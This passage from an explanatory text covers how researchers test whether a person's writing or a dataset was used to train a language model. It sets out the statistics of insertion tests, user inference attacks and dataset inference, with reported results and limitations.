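In the main test, μ was 0.0221 and σ was 0.0309. With 13 pairs, the standard deviation of the average is 0.0309 / √13, or about 0.0086. If the documents had no effect, the average would exceed 1.645 of these standard deviations, or 0.014, only about 5% of the time. With an expected average of 0.0221, it should exceed that cut-off about 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% *power*. When Banaei and colleagues drew sets of 13 pairs from their data, the test succeeded in 81% of them.

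The general formula for this power and a 5% error rate is:

pairs needed ≈ (2.49 × σ / μ)²

The test therefore needs many more documents when the comparison model is noisier. It needs 14 pairs with the model trained in a different order and 87 with the model from before mid-training.

A simpler test counts the pairs in which the inserted document gained more than its partner. If insertion had no effect, the coin flip would give each inserted document an even chance of gaining more, and the chance of at least 10 of 13 doing so would be 4.6%. At the actual success rate of 85.4% per pair, this would happen about 89% of the time. The coin flips guarantee the false positive rate, just as the random draw does for a planted canary, so this test would answer Zhang and colleagues' objection. But an author would have needed to prepare pairs of texts and flip the coins before publishing anything.

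The figure of 13 also depends on this experiment's well-matched partners and unusually good comparison model. When the researchers compared 13 unused arXiv papers with unused StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Averaging over more documents reduces noise that differs from document to document, but it doesn't remove a shift that all the papers share, so adding documents when the comparison group is badly chosen only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

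### Testing whether an author is in the data

A person's posts or emails form a natural collection. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, developed a test for people who want to know whether a company has trained on their writing. It works on models that rank possible next words without giving their probabilities:

1. The auditor trains ten shadow models on other people's texts.
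2. For each of these people, the auditor submits their texts to a shadow model and records how highly it ranks each word that actually comes next.
3. The auditor counts how many words fall into each range of ranks and trains a classifier to tell members from non-members by these counts.
4. The auditor submits the texts of the person in question to the target model and gives the resulting counts to the classifier.

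The main target was a small model that predicted the next word in Reddit comments. With 300 people in the training data, the test separated them perfectly from 300 others. The model was no more accurate on its training texts, where it predicted 18.4% of words correctly, than on new ones, where it predicted 20.6%. But it ranked rare words much higher in sentences it had trained on. Overall accuracy didn't show this difference because it depends mostly on common words.

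Rare words also let the auditor use fewer queries. When the auditor chose the text with the rarest words, the test had an AUC of 0.8 to 0.9 with a single query, depending on the task. But the test needs the model to return a long list of ranked words. For the Reddit model, the AUC was 0.998 with the top 500 words and 0.65 with the top 50.

The test weakened as the number of people in the training data grew. With 4,000 people, its AUC was about 0.9, but fewer than 80% of the people it flagged were members when half the people tested were members. It did noticeably worse with 10,000 people, and Song and Shmatikov expected it to fail with many tens of thousands. It did no better than guessing against a model trained with differential privacy for each person, at an ε of 4.1. That model was also less accurate, predicting 15% of words correctly.

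This is the easier kind of person-level test, because the auditor has the texts that the model may have trained on. Each Reddit user had also written at least 150 posts. The test missed many more members in two of the three tasks when part of the tested text was the person's other writing.

#### Using texts that the model never saw

Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, tried the harder version, in which the attacker has other texts by the same person. They fine-tuned a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters on the writing of half the people in a dataset. They set aside 10% of each person's texts for the attacker and never trained on those. For m such texts, the score is:

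score = average over the m texts of (log probability in the fine-tuned model − log probability in the original model)

A high score suggests that the fine-tuning data included the person.

| Dataset | What counts as a person | Number | Median texts each | AUC | TPR at an FPR of 1% | TPR at an FPR of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | Sender | 136 | 279 | 0.88 | 4.4% | 27.9% |
| CC News | News website | 2,839 | 87 | 0.66 | 4.3% | 11.0% |
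| arXiv abstracts | First author | 16,511 | 30 | 0.57 | 2.2% | 8.4% |
| Reddit comments | Username | 5,194 | 144 | 0.56 | 1.5% | 7.1% |

The Enron emails came from employees of a US energy company that collapsed in 2001. They were the easiest to attack, probably because there were few senders and emails contain names and signatures. But the low-FPR result is based on only 68 senders in each group, so 4.4% is three people, and a single false accusation would push the FPR above 1%.

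Repeating the same phrase can make it easier to detect that a person's writing was used in training. When the researchers inserted the same ten-token phrase into every comment by some Reddit users, the AUC for those users rose from 0.56 to 0.65. A fixed email signature could have the same effect.

More texts helped the attacker, but much less than the square-root rule would suggest. On CC News, the AUC rose from 0.62 with one article to 0.68 with 50. If the noise in each article had been independent, 50 articles would have raised it to about 0.98. Texts by one author share topics and style, so their scores tend to be high or low together. If any two of an author's scores have a correlation of ρ (rho), then:

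standard deviation of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)

With ρ at 0.1, even an unlimited number of texts would reduce the noise only as much as ten independent ones.

The attack also relies on the effect that misled the arXiv test. The attacker's texts were never in the training data, so their scores rise only because the model has become better at similar writing. Banaei and colleagues had to remove this effect to test for a particular document. The fine-tuned model kept improving on new texts by people in its training data but got worse on texts by everyone else.

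As a result, the attack may confuse a person with someone who writes like them. The non-members in these tests were random people from the same dataset, so the FPR is an average over them. Someone whose close colleagues were in the data could be much more likely to be wrongly identified as a member, and testing more of that person's emails wouldn't fix that.

Stopping the fine-tuning early gave little protection. On CC News, the attack reached 95% of its final AUC in the first 5% of training. Limiting how much each person contributes worked better. For websites with an added phrase, the AUC fell from 0.77 when each site contributed 100 articles to almost chance when each contributed five.

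Per-email differential privacy (ε = 32) reduced the Enron AUC from 0.88 to 0.68. It didn't reduce the TPR at a 1% FPR, although that figure is again based on a handful of people. As in the medical audit, the guarantee covered records rather than people.

### Dataset inference

When there is no good comparison model, a tester can pool many weak attacks instead. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, designed a test for an author who has published text that a developer may have used, and similar text that nobody else has seen. A trusted third party, such as a court's expert, would run it:

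1. The expert divides both the published and the unseen passages into two halves.
2. The expert runs 52 membership attacks on every passage.
3. Using the first halves, the expert trains a simple model to find the weighted mix of attack scores that best separates published from unseen passages.
4. The expert applies this mix to the second halves and tests whether the published passages look more like training data on average.

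Fitting the weights on one half and testing on the other keeps chance patterns from being counted as evidence. The weights matter because different attacks work on different kinds of text.

Attacks that are nearly useless on one passage can still help when a test pools many passages. If a combined score has an AUC of only 0.55 and is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, about 390 passages per group give the test 80% power at a 5% false positive rate.

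Maini and colleagues tested Pythia models on 20 parts of the Pile, using the original split into training and unseen text. With 1,000 passages, the test detected the training text in every part, and about 100 passages were enough for more than half of the parts. It gave no false positives when it compared two groups of unseen text.

They counted a p-value below 0.1 as a detection. That threshold alone should produce a false positive in one test in ten, but their method of combining ten repeated tests makes it much stricter. For example, ten p-values of 0.5 would combine to 0.999. This strictness helps explain why there were no false positives, and it makes the successful detections more convincing.

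The weak point is the unseen text, which must differ from the published text only in being unpublished. Maini and colleagues suggest using earlier drafts, but a final version is usually more polished than its drafts, which may make it easier for a model to predict.

Publishing a text can also affect the test's result. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, and that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". Even if a developer removed every passage of the books from a model's training data, the model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because the data would still include reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. The test would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the books. This problem is serious for famous works but much smaller for an obscure blog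 that nobody quotes.

Most people don't have a set of unpublished writing suitable for comparison. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes having a language model write the comparison text in the author's style. Because generated text may differ from real text, the method checks whether adding the attack scores separates the two better than the wording alone does.

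In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested both methods on Pythia with 2,000 documents from each group. The version with real unseen text was right in 28 of 32 tests, and all four errors were failures to detect training data. The version with generated text was right in only 12, which is worse than always answering "not used". The researchers attribute this to the small amount of text available to train the generator.

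They also tried these methods and a third one on later models and on the practice and exam questions that developers use to measure a model's ability. On the questions, differences between two sets caused the method with real text to wrongly indicate training. Overall, the three methods gave the correct answer in 201 of 335 tests.
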